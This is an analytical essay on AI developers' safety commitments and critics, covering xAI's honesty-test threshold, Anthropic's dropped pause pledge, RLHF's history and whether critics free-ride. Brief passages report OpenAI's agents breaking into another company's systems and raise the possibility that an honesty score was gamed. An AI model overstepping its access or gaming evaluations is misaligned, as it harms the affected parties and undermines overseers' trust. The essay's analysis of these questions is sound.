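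xAI offers a more recent example, which Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and is itself a critic. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Perhaps xAI had worked on honesty. It might also have worked on the test, or just been lucky, and a score that lands one point on the right side of a company's own limit can't settle which.

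A test that companies can't prepare for can help distinguish real improvement from improvement that is only for appearance. The 2018 facial analysis results are convincing partly because the companies didn't have the photos. The transparency index is much easier to game, since companies know the questions and can write their own answers. Embedded evaluators could in principle check those answers against internal records.

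A narrow improvement can be made in good faith, since an engineering team with a month to spare will reasonably start with the fault that newspapers reported. A disclosure that a company makes for show can still be useful later. AI21 Labs published its energy use in 2024, so outsiders could see that it stopped doing so in 2025.

### Two demands, two outcomes

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. For some people those shares were most of what they owned. The next day Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was embarrassed, and that he hadn't known about the clause. Within a week, after Vox published some of the documents, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares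 and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

Altman also said that OpenAI had been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month before the story came out. Outsiders can't check this, but even if it's true, exposure probably made a difference. New exit paperwork would have done nothing for people who had already signed the old version, and OpenAI announced their release only after the press had asked about them.

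In the second case, by contrast, Anthropic removed a pledge from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if a model became dangerous enough and the safeguards weren't ready. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

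The pledge was dropped even though critics had been watching this policy for years. Stein-Perlman had written about an earlier rewrite in 2024, and the Midas Project tracks such changes. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Anthropic's defenders have a reasonable case for dropping the pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Under the pledge, finding that a model was dangerous could have led to a ruinous pause while competitors kept going, so staff had a reason not to find it. If Karnofsky is right, dropping the pledge may have made Anthropic's risk assessments more honest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's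 chief scientist, said the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy also relies on published risk reports, which outsiders such as METR have since reviewed.

Gallagher accepts much of this diagnosis, but she thinks the pledge failed because it bound Anthropic alone, and that the law should set minimum standards for everybody. She also describes a side effect of trying to hold companies to their word. A California law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a second, thinner document to comply with it, and left its detailed promises in a policy that the law didn't cover. Gallagher calls this an exercise in minimizing commitments, though it could also be seen as ordinary legal caution. Either way, companies have a reason to promise less if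 breaking a promise has worse consequences.

The two outcomes probably differed mostly because OpenAI had less to lose. Releasing former employees from an agreement cost it little money and gave its competitors no advantage, whereas Anthropic could have lost its position in the industry by pausing. This limits what embarrassment can do, because a few bad headlines harm a developer less than falling behind its competitors.

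The demand on OpenAI was also much simpler than a demand to pause. Anyone could read the clause and see that it was unfair, and OpenAI could fix it with a letter. Whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause depends on disputed tests that few outsiders can repeat. The clause also hurt OpenAI's own workers, whom it needed to keep and recruit, while failing to pause mainly puts strangers at risk, and they can't complain as victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

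Two cases can't prove a rule, and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven shows that critics sometimes win concessions that are expensive for the company. Scrutiny may also have delayed the end of Anthropic's pledge or improved its replacement. Developers can also pause without a pledge. Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, months after it had dropped its own.

Gallagher's other examples suggest that companies accused of breaking their own rules more often explain themselves than back down:

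- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for a model that good at hacking. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous. Two outside commentators thought it was clear.
- Google released a much-improved version of its Deep Think mode in February 2026 and, when the Midas Project asked about safety tests, pointed to those for an older model. It then said it had done more tests. A week later it published a model card, a summary of a model's abilities and risks, for what appears to have been the newer model underneath.

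Google may have planned to publish that card all along. If it published sooner because of the questions, the public got the document earlier, but the product stayed on sale.

### What can other industries add?

Evidence from other industries is useful because it covers many more cases, but it is only an analogy, and how far it applies to AI depends on the details of each industry.

The closest comparison is with software security, where researchers have long argued about whether to publish a flaw before the company has repaired it. Ashish Arora and three co-authors studied this in a 2010 paper, using records from CERT, a center that coordinates reports of software flaws, and from another security database. They found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. This supports the idea that publicity speeds up fixes, and the evidence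 covers many flaws rather than a few famous ones. But a published software flaw lets criminals attack the company's customers straight away, which makes delay more harmful. A developer's dropped pledge gives criminals no such opening, so the result is most relevant to specific, repairable faults in AI products, such as a chatbot that leaks phone numbers.

Campaigns against cages for hens are more relevant to promises. Since the mid-2010s, animal welfare groups have pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, often by threatening a public campaign against one company at a time. Hundreds of companies pledged to stop. In the United States, the share of hens kept outside cages rose from roughly a tenth to about two-fifths by 2024. State laws banning the sale of eggs from caged hens caused some of that rise, and some large grocers have fallen behind on their pledges. Still, the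 campaigns show that companies will sometimes accept a lasting cost under public pressure.

Cage-free pledges have deadlines, and outsiders can check what a company buys, which probably helped. The campaigners also got many competitors to make the same pledge, so no company had to bear the extra cost alone. By contrast, the condition in Anthropic's pledge was hard to check, and Anthropic's competitors had not agreed to stop if Anthropic did.

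The weakest analogy concerns the public rather than companies. Critics of AI include people who write technical reports and people who block office doors, and each group may worry that the other is hurting its cause. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested a version of this worry in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. All participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. They supported the moderates more if the radicals used extreme tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect.

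If the same holds for AI, a group that asks for outside testing might gain support when other protesters do something drastic, but not when they only call for a total ban. But the experiments measured what strangers said after reading a short description. An executive whose office protesters have just blockaded might refuse to meet any critics.

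## Have warnings and safety research sped up AI development?

Warnings and safety research have probably sped up AI development, though nobody knows by how much. People who feared advanced AI helped three leading companies get started, a technique that safety researchers developed made chatbots more useful, and safety-minded recruits have given companies talent and credibility. The effect of each on speed depends on what everyone else would have done without it.

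### Did warnings help to found the leading companies?

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and suggested that this could one day earn him a Nobel Peace Prize, according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.) Altman's reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI.

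Altman isn't a neutral source. Yudkowsky had spent years warning that projects like OpenAI's could kill everyone, so thanking him for their progress may partly have been a way to needle him. But other sources bear on the claims about both companies.

The claim about DeepMind is well supported. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, which summarizes Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, says two of its founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, were looking for money in 2010. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel invested. Another *Book review* of Mallaby says Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and mainstream. If AGI research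 was mainstream by then, the founders could probably have found other backers within two or three years, so the introduction may have saved them about that much time.

Warnings don't explain why Legg wanted to build AGI, though. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he traced his expectations to a book he read around 2001 by Ray Kurzweil, an enthusiast for the technology. Asked whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities, Legg said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities," but he thought much of the progress would have happened "before too long anyway", because researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has had it too. He also pointed out that DeepMind had made safety research more respectable. Around 2013, its first safety hire would work on safety only part-time because he feared it would hurt his career.

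The best evidence on OpenAI is its founders' correspondence, much of which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In a November email that OpenAI later published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk was mainly afraid of DeepMind, which he said was causing him "extreme mental stress".

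Both men had come across the warnings by then. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that an AI far more capable than people could escape their control. Musk recommended it on Twitter that summer, and Altman praised it on his blog early in 2015. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* says that both also met Bostrom that year. This is better evidence that warnings in general played a role than that Yudkowsky's role was decisive.

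The emails also contain a rare record of OpenAI's leaders discussing a critic's argument. In January 2016 someone sent Musk a blog post in which the writer Scott Alexander argued that giving away AI research could help a reckless person build something dangerous. Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime. Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI did become much less open, but Sutskever may have held this view before reading the post, and the company also had commercial reasons to share less.

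Big companies were already investing in AI without critics drawing their attention to it. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding for OpenAI because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. But OpenAI probably did affect how soon the public got chatbots. Google announced a capable one, LaMDA, in May 2021 but didn't offer the public one until 2023, after ChatGPT took off. Without OpenAI, much of the technology would probably still have existed, but the rush to release it might have started a year or more later.

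Anthropic has the clearest financial link to people worried about AI. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021 and presented it as a more safety-conscious company. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that most of the $580 million Anthropic had just raised came from rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping movements whose members commonly fear an AI catastrophe. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, was by far the largest investor.

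Even so, Anthropic's founders might well have found money elsewhere. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and investors were already backing people with that sort of experience. That same spring, Inflection AI raised $225 million by promising to make it easier to talk to computers. Without safety-minded investors, Anthropic's founders might have started with less money, or stayed at OpenAI and built large models there.

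The argument that warnings sped up AI has three premises: warnings convinced some people that AGI was possible and important, some of those people started or funded companies, and those companies brought powerful AI sooner than others would have. The first two are fairly well supported. The conclusion depends on the third, which is much less certain. Two of the most important advances owed little to fear of AI: a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition at the University of Toronto, and the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that chatbots still use. But OpenAI was partly a reaction to DeepMind, and Anthropic to OpenAI, so a small influence on DeepMind's founding in 2010 could have had larger effects later.

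Some of Yudkowsky's influence also predates his warnings. He set up his institute in 2000 to build advanced AI, and only later decided that this was likely to be disastrous. Anyone he excited about AGI before then was responding to his enthusiasm, so their later work is weak evidence that warnings backfire.

### How did safety research make chatbots more useful?

A good backflip is hard to define with a formula but easy to recognize. So in 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind used human judgments to teach a simulated figure to do one, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The figure learned the move after people had judged less than 1% of what it did, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Paul Christiano*.

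Developers later applied it to chatbots, in roughly these steps:

1. The company trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. If a user types "How do I descale a kettle?", the model may reply with five more questions about kettles, because lists of questions are common online.
2. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them.
3. The model writes several answers to each new question, and people rank them.
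4. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher, that chance is about 73%.
5. The company adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained in step 2.

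The people ranking the answers can mark one down for explaining how to poison someone, or for being rambling or useless, so the same training makes the chatbot both safer and easier to sell. In tests that OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

Christiano defended his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks that the simplest plausible ways to align powerful AI involve people judging what it does, and that researchers had to get a basic version working before they could study harder cases, such as when an AI's plan is too complicated for anyone to judge without help. He didn't claim that all RLHF research was good. He responded to the charge that RLHF had sped up AI by saying it had made little difference to companies' profits so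 far, since imitation (step 2) worked nearly as well. He also argued that holding back a useful technique might only delay progress, which would then arrive more suddenly.

The post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, appeared about two months after ChatGPT, and one commenter found that part baffling. The commenter attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter gave no calculation, and RLHF probably deserves only some of the credit. ChatGPT was also free, had a simple chat window and ran on a newer model than GPT-3. OpenAI had been selling models trained with the help of human ratings since January 2022, with much less excitement. But Christiano probably underrated RLHF. In OpenAI's 2022 tests, imitation training alone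 helped clearly less than the full procedure.

The answer depends on whether companies would have adopted RLHF at about the same time without Christiano's research. Another comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that they would have. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. According to the comment, he would pretty obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good.

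If that's right, the research did little to speed up AI, but it also deserves less credit for making chatbots safer, because Schulman's version would have done that too. Its remaining value would be what safety researchers learned by starting early and looking for failures that a product team might have ignored. Christiano's defense is strongest if this knowledge helps with more powerful models, which is not yet known.

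### Should safety-minded people work for developers?

A reputation for caring about humanity can help a company hire. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's founding team. He told Musk that the team was saying DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI also raised each founding member's pay by $100,000, so it didn't rely on idealism alone. Two months later, though, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that a researcher earning $800,000 a year at Facebook was close to accepting an offer worth about $300,000. OpenAI's mission was broader than safety, but these emails suggest that a reputation for good intentions was worth a lot of money in recruitment.

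This gives safety-minded people a reason to worry about what they contribute by joining. Remmelt Ellen put the case against it in a 2024 post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. He gave four reasons:

- Safety researchers can't invent general methods fast enough to contain models that other engineers keep making more complex.
- Their findings help companies to sell products, or suggest dangerous new abilities to build.
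- Companies change under competitive pressure, and managers can then order safety staff to do other work.
- Looking serious about safety helps companies to recruit idealists, lobby politicians and attract customers.

RLHF is a good example of the second reason, and the departures from OpenAI's safety team in 2024 give the third some support. But the argument depends on the first. The other three are drawbacks that could well be worth accepting if safety research inside companies might prevent a catastrophe, but if it can't, there is little benefit to outweigh them. The post asserts the first reason with little support, and researchers disagree widely about it.

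The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which lists jobs at AI developers, disagreed, replying that for some of its readers even a non-safety job at a developer could be the best career step. In its published advice, which Ellen quotes, the charity says that a leading but careful AI project could be "a huge force for good". It also describes the line between safety and capabilities research as "extremely fuzzy" and tells readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organization that might do great harm.

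This case depends most on the word "careful". Ellen asked whether 80,000 Hours really thought DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were careful. He also pointed out that people can click through from a job listing to an application without seeing the advice. 80,000 Hours had removed one job he complained about because it looked more focused on capabilities than when it was first listed. It kept most of the others.

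A commenter on Ellen's post offered a different defense, arguing that if a safety-minded person turns down a job, someone slightly less skilled and much less worried will take it, and the company will carry on with one fewer cautious employee. Ellen answered that this treats the choice as purely individual. She argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar groups all stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would notice, and some of its members might start trying to restrict the companies.

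The commenter's argument works best for jobs with plenty of qualified applicants and badly for the researchers companies compete hardest to hire. Companies pay these researchers so much because they are hard to replace. They could speed up development a good deal by joining, but they would also have the most influence inside the company, so this doesn't settle whether they should join.

Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which grew out of Yudkowsky's original institute, went further in 2025 and advised people who fear extinction not to work at frontier developers. His advice assumes that these companies are heading for disaster and that employees can't change their course enough to make up for the help they give. Many safety researchers inside companies would accept some version of the first assumption, so the disagreement is mainly about the second. Employee protests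 have led to a dropped Pentagon contract but have also failed several times, so the record doesn't clearly favor either side.

### Would it be better to oppose the companies?

Alexander began a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten by imagining that oil companies and environmental activists all belonged to one "fossil fuel community", went to the same parties and sometimes swapped jobs. He thought relations between AI developers and the people worried about them were about as odd, and asked why the worried people didn't behave more like Greenpeace.

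He mostly defended the odd arrangement. He argued that a shaming campaign would most hurt the companies that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful companies such as Facebook would overtake them. Safety researchers would also lose access to the latest models and the goodwill of other AI researchers, who might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

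He illustrated the choice with invented dates, asking whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook to build it in 2044. He conceded that the answer might change if the real dates were 2030 and 2060, because thirty years could be enough to work out how to make it safe. So his argument depends on how much time a slowdown adds, compared with how much less careful the next company is.

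Events since then have weakened his assumption about careful companies. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. But both paused some training in 2026, so there may still be a difference between them and less careful companies that is worth protecting.

In December 2022 Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, argued in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about AI had dismissed a slowdown without properly considering it. Societies have held back from other valuable technologies, including human cloning and some kinds of vaccine research. She also questioned whether an AI race is worth winning, since a country gains nothing by finishing first if hastily built AI would probably kill everyone no matter who builds it.

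This argument depends on whether enough powerful people can be persuaded of the danger. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may still want to win the race, even if a better-informed government would not. Grace thought persuasion was more feasible than her peers assumed. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has agreed to slow down.

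Grace and Alexander disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Alexander was willing to support rules that slowed every company, even rules he disliked as "a sort-of-libertarian", and he took seriously the idea that a treaty with China might be easier than solving the technical problem. He opposed slowing only the companies most willing to listen. A campaign for a law covering every developer in a country largely avoids his objection within that country, but not the part about China.

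### Should insiders say publicly what they think?

In 2025, Bagiński and Buteau argued that many employees who joined AI developers for safety reasons think the race to build AGI is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control, and would prefer a ban on it. They called on these employees to say publicly, even if in more diplomatic terms, that a saner world would coordinate not to build AGI yet.

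The argument works only if many employees hold this view, officials and the public take their silence as reassurance, and speaking out does more good than the resulting loss of influence does harm. The last condition is decisive, and employees of AI developers disagreed about it in the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*.

An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. The employee often said such things inside the company with few social consequences, and still thought the work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic more influence. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined to make a public statement because he thought a ban was politically unrealistic and wasn't convinced that the current approach was doomed. He thought a statement would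 either go unnoticed or annoy the people he was trying to influence. He didn't expect to be fired for making one, but he expected that a researcher who criticized the race on podcasts would stop getting permission to appear on them. He was more optimistic about circulating an internal memo.

His main opponent in the discussion replied that several elected officials had remarked on how rarely anyone at the companies asks the world to stop them. The officials wondered why staff don't say so if the companies are as frightened as critics claim. This evidence is secondhand, but it's the kind the second premise needs. He thought even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. The DeepMind researcher would have been shocked if more than 50 employees across the industry made a statement that strong.

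The 1,100 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 show that many employees will publicly support a slowdown when their employer approves, but we still don't know how many would do so against their employer's wishes. The signatures don't prove him wrong, because the wording was looser and two of the companies endorsed it.

Some people also risk more than others by speaking out. A famous scientist has more influence to lose than a junior engineer, but officials are more likely to read the scientist's criticism. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks of AI, which was easier for him at 75, with a Turing Award, than it would be for a young engineer with a mortgage.

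### When do insiders and outsiders need each other?

An insider who wants a delay often needs outsiders to be watching. Suppose a safety researcher warns her manager that skipping a test will look terrible if it gets out. The warning is persuasive only if a reporter or regulator would criticize the company for skipping it. Outsiders need insiders too, because a campaigner who demands "more testing" may not know which test would reveal the fault.

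Outsiders can undermine safety researchers inside AI companies by treating every developer as equally bad whatever it does. A researcher who wants her company to delay a launch can then no longer tell her managers that critics will give the company credit for it. Her managers might also start to see their safety staff as a source of bad publicity and stop consulting them.

Insiders undermine outsiders when a company can point to its safety team as proof that everything is under control and the team can't publicly disagree. Bagiński and Buteau's supporters worry most about this. The risk is lower if employees can speak freely, or if everyone understands that a company with a safety team may not follow its advice. Insiders' private access is also less useful when an executive refuses and there is no public pressure to fall back on. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes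 how, for years, researchers, executives and policymakers held most discussions of AI safety in private, often at the expense of reaching the public.

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says that safety researchers and opponents of the companies differ much more in culture than in substance, and that he too would like AI development to go more slowly. One of his examples is the argument over whether safety researchers should pay for ChatGPT, which people feel strongly about even though it brings OpenAI a negligible amount of money. He may be right about many of their quarrels, but people who disagree about whether today's safety methods could work will still disagree about whether a friend should take a job at Anthropic.

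## Do critics free-ride on developers' safety work?

Most critics probably don't free-ride unfairly. People can benefit from a company's precautions without owing the company anything, especially if the company created the danger. But it is reasonable to worry that critics may ask for expensive safeguards because other people will pay for them. Developers have a free-riding problem too, because each one gains when its competitors are careful.

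### What is the charge?

A full version of the argument would go like this:

1. Developers' safety work benefits everyone.
2. Critics share in the benefit.
3. Critics don't bear a fair share of the cost.
4. Anyone who shares in a benefit without bearing a fair share of its cost acts unfairly, or loses the standing to complain about how others provide it.
5. Therefore critics act unfairly, or have no standing to complain.

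This argument is a reconstruction, because no prominent defender of the companies seems to have made all of it in public. Jensen Huang's complaint that pessimism scares away investment in safer AI comes fairly close, but he accused critics of reducing safety work, not of benefiting from it without contributing.

In the forum post *Astronomical waste and conscientious objection*, the suspected free-riders are people who leave unpopular campaigning to others, not the critics who take it on. The post imagines a conflict between AI developers and people who want to slow them down, and asks what someone should do who shares the second group's fear but values technological progress too much to join them. It compares this person to conscientious objectors in the world wars, whom others accused of free-riding and cowardice, and suggests doing equally demanding work on alignment.

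### Is developers' safety work a public good?

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, distinguishes public goods from club goods such as satellite networks, which many people can use at once but whose owners can keep others out. Published safety research is a public good. Research that a company keeps to itself is more like a club good, though the company may be the only one with access to it.

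Developers keep some of their safety research private. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen wrote after leaving OpenAI that the company didn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it did publish most of its research on existential risk, though he said his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, recalled pushback against publishing research that drew attention to such risks. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A senior researcher at Anthropic said staff were generally very free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. These few anecdotes can't show what fraction of the research stays secret.

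The post suggests several selfish motives for secrecy. A company might want customers to think it is the only safe one, or want a head start if the law gets stricter. It might also hide a technique that works but costs too much to use, to avoid being asked why it doesn't use it. But according to the post, mundane reasons such as a lack of time probably explain most unpublished work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also mentions the fear of helping competitors and the effort of writing a paper. Some secrecy benefits the public, since instructions for getting around a model's safeguards would help criminals.

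Critics may also cause some of the secrecy. If a company publishes an alarming test result and gets worse headlines than competitors that never ran the test, it has a reason to withhold the next one.

Safety work can still benefit everyone when the developer keeps it secret. If a secret training method stops a chatbot from helping a user make nerve gas, people on the subway are safer even though nobody outside the company has read about the method. The secrecy mostly hurts competitors and outside researchers, who could have used the method to make other models safer.

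A better objection is that much safety work only repairs a danger the company created. If a factory fits a filter to its chimney, the neighbors breathe cleaner air than they would without the filter, but dirtier air than they would without the factory, so they don't owe the owner for the filter. A defender of AI developers could reply that somebody else would have built the technology anyway, less carefully. This reply works best for research that other companies can use, and much less well for a company's fixes to its own chatbot. An owner who invents a better filter and gives away the plans has done a favor to people who live near other factories. Anthropic did something like this when it published its work on Constitutional AI, a way of training a model with a written list of principles.

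Customers also cover part of the cost of safety work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. These might be travel agencies, for example, whose language model sometimes gives travelers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. Such errors damage the agencies' reputations, so they will pay more for a safer model. The supplier may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over fees and doesn't capture the full value of the improvement. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. Customers have much less reason to pay a particular supplier to prevent those.

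Blomquist and colleagues add that calling safety a shared responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers, who have the most power over how safe AI is. That seems right, because a bystander may well benefit from a safer model but can't decide how long its developer tests it.

### Do critics contribute anything?

Outsiders find faults that companies missed, and often report them without pay. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) recommended that people "reproach failures to ensure that systems are developed safely" and praise companies that meet high standards. On that view, even a critic who does no research can contribute, as long as the reproach is accurate.

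Nobody has worked out how large a critic's fair share would be. The philosopher A. John Simmons suggests that people should share the burdens of a scheme in proportion to the benefits they get from it. A developer gets revenue from a trusted product as well as protection from disaster, while a member of the public gets a tiny part of the total benefit. By that measure, a few hours of careful fault-finding might be more than a critic's fair share.

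Some critics, such as people who only post insults about AI companies, don't make anyone safer. But billions of people who say nothing about AI benefit just as much from safety work and contribute just as little to it, and nobody accuses them of free-riding. If the insulting critics treat developers unfairly, it is probably by insulting them rather than by free-riding.

Developers may also benefit from safety work they didn't pay for. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that visible warning signs push companies to spend more on safety. If a charity pays for research that makes those signs less common, companies may feel less pressure and spend less, so the charity's money partly replaces theirs. The argument doesn't apply to research that has little effect on warning signs, such as ways to verify a treaty. It is also theoretical, but developers could plausibly free-ride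 in this way on people who worry about them.

Other critics, such as Remmelt Ellen in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, deny that there is any benefit to share. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* also gives a reason for doubt, suggesting that the research might help reckless companies get ahead, because cautious companies may turn down profitable contracts on safety grounds while reckless ones ignore even convincing research.

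Critics who reject developers' safety work could be wrong about it and benefit from it anyway, just as someone who thinks vaccines are useless still catches fewer diseases when the neighbors are vaccinated. But their rejection makes it harder to argue that they have accepted a benefit and owe something in return.

### Does fairness require critics to pay?

The usual basis for such a debt is what philosophers call the principle of fair play. Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes two classic versions. In 1955 H. L. A. Hart wrote that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, those who have followed the rules have a right to the same compliance from others who benefited. In 1964 John Rawls added that the scheme must be just and need nearly everyone's cooperation, and that a person owes a share only after accepting the benefits.

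Robert Nozick rejected the principle with a story that the Mises Institute quotes. Your neighbors set up a public address system and assign each resident a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window to listen, and after 138 days it is your turn. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up your day, since you might not think the entertainment was worth a day of your time, and even if you did, you might prefer to spend the day on something else.

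Simmons distinguishes between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. Suppose a mad doctor kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and more intelligent. He has benefited, but it would be absurd to say he accepted the benefit. As a first approximation, Simmons says that accepting a benefit involves wanting it, trying to get it, or at least not trying to avoid it.

Three invented critics show how much these differences matter. Ana uses a chatbot every day and complains online about the company that makes it. Ben avoids AI and campaigns for a ban. Chloe uses chatbots and spends her evenings reporting their faults for free.

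| | Ana, a daily user | Ben, who avoids AI | Chloe, who reports faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | Owes the same restraint that developers show | Same as Ana | Same as Ana |
| Rawls | Owes a share if the safety work is part of a just joint scheme | Owes nothing if he has accepted nothing | Might owe a share, but has probably contributed it |
| Nozick | Owes only what she agreed to pay | Owes nothing | Owes only what she agreed to pay |
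| Simmons | Might owe a share, because she chose the product | Probably owes nothing | Might owe a share, but has probably contributed it |

Hart's version requires only that people who benefit from the enterprise follow the same rules as everyone else in it. If several developers agree not to release untested models, they can complain about another developer that releases one. Ana, Ben and Chloe have never released a model, so they already comply with that rule.

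The charge fits Ana best, since she went looking for a chatbot that wouldn't give her dangerous advice. But she has paid whatever the company asked, even if her account is free, because the company chose not to charge for it. The standard example of a free-rider in *Moral Free Riding* (Cullity 1995) is a passenger who takes public transport without buying a ticket. Ana is more like a passenger with a valid ticket who complains about the brakes. Buying a product doesn't normally oblige anyone to be polite about it or to help pay for its testing.

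Ana might reply that she can't owe the industry anything because it treats other people badly. Simmons would disagree. He argues that a person's duty depends on whether she herself gets a fair share of the benefits, and he thinks people can have duties of fair play even within unjust schemes. An illustrator who believes a company took her drawings without permission would have a stronger excuse than Ana.

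Ben can't avoid being safer when a chatbot refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* points out that people can't "accept" public goods such as national defense in any usual sense. Ben might still count as accepting the protection on a loose reading of Simmons's first approximation, since he presumably wants it. But his failure to turn it down is little evidence that he accepts it, because he has no way to turn it down.

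Cullity thinks people can sometimes owe a share even for benefits they never chose, so it isn't enough for Ben to say that he didn't ask. But Cullity also wants to rule out predatory demands. In his example, a man leaves his shoes outside overnight, and enterprising elves repair them well and send him a bill. If he had to pay, in fairness everyone would have to pay for every unrequested favor that was worth its price. Nearly everyone would be worse off under that rule, so the man may refuse to pay.

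A demand that Ben help pay for AI safety seems to fail the same test. If he owes developers for reducing a danger they helped create, then by the same reasoning pedestrians would owe carmakers for brakes. Companies could then make money by creating dangers and charging the public to reduce them.

### Can a free-rider still be right?

Suppose a man who never buys a ticket tells the driver that the bus's brakes are failing. The driver should check the brakes, because the man's dishonesty has no effect on them. The transit company may still fine him for riding without a ticket.

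It could affect how far the driver trusts him if his word were the only evidence. That matters for some criticism of AI companies, such as an anonymous claim about what a manager said in a meeting. Trust in the critic hardly matters for a published prompt that makes a chatbot reveal phone numbers, since the company can test it.

Losing the standing to complain is a narrower problem. The fare dodger would look ridiculous scolding another passenger for not paying, and a critic who hides his own test results is badly placed to accuse a developer of secrecy. People may reasonably resent his hypocrisy, but it doesn't show that the developer should keep its results secret. Even if every premise of the free-riding argument were true, a developer would still need to consider whether the criticism was correct.

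### Do critics ask for too much?

The more serious version of the charge is about incentives. People who don't pay for a safeguard have less reason to care whether it is worth the money.

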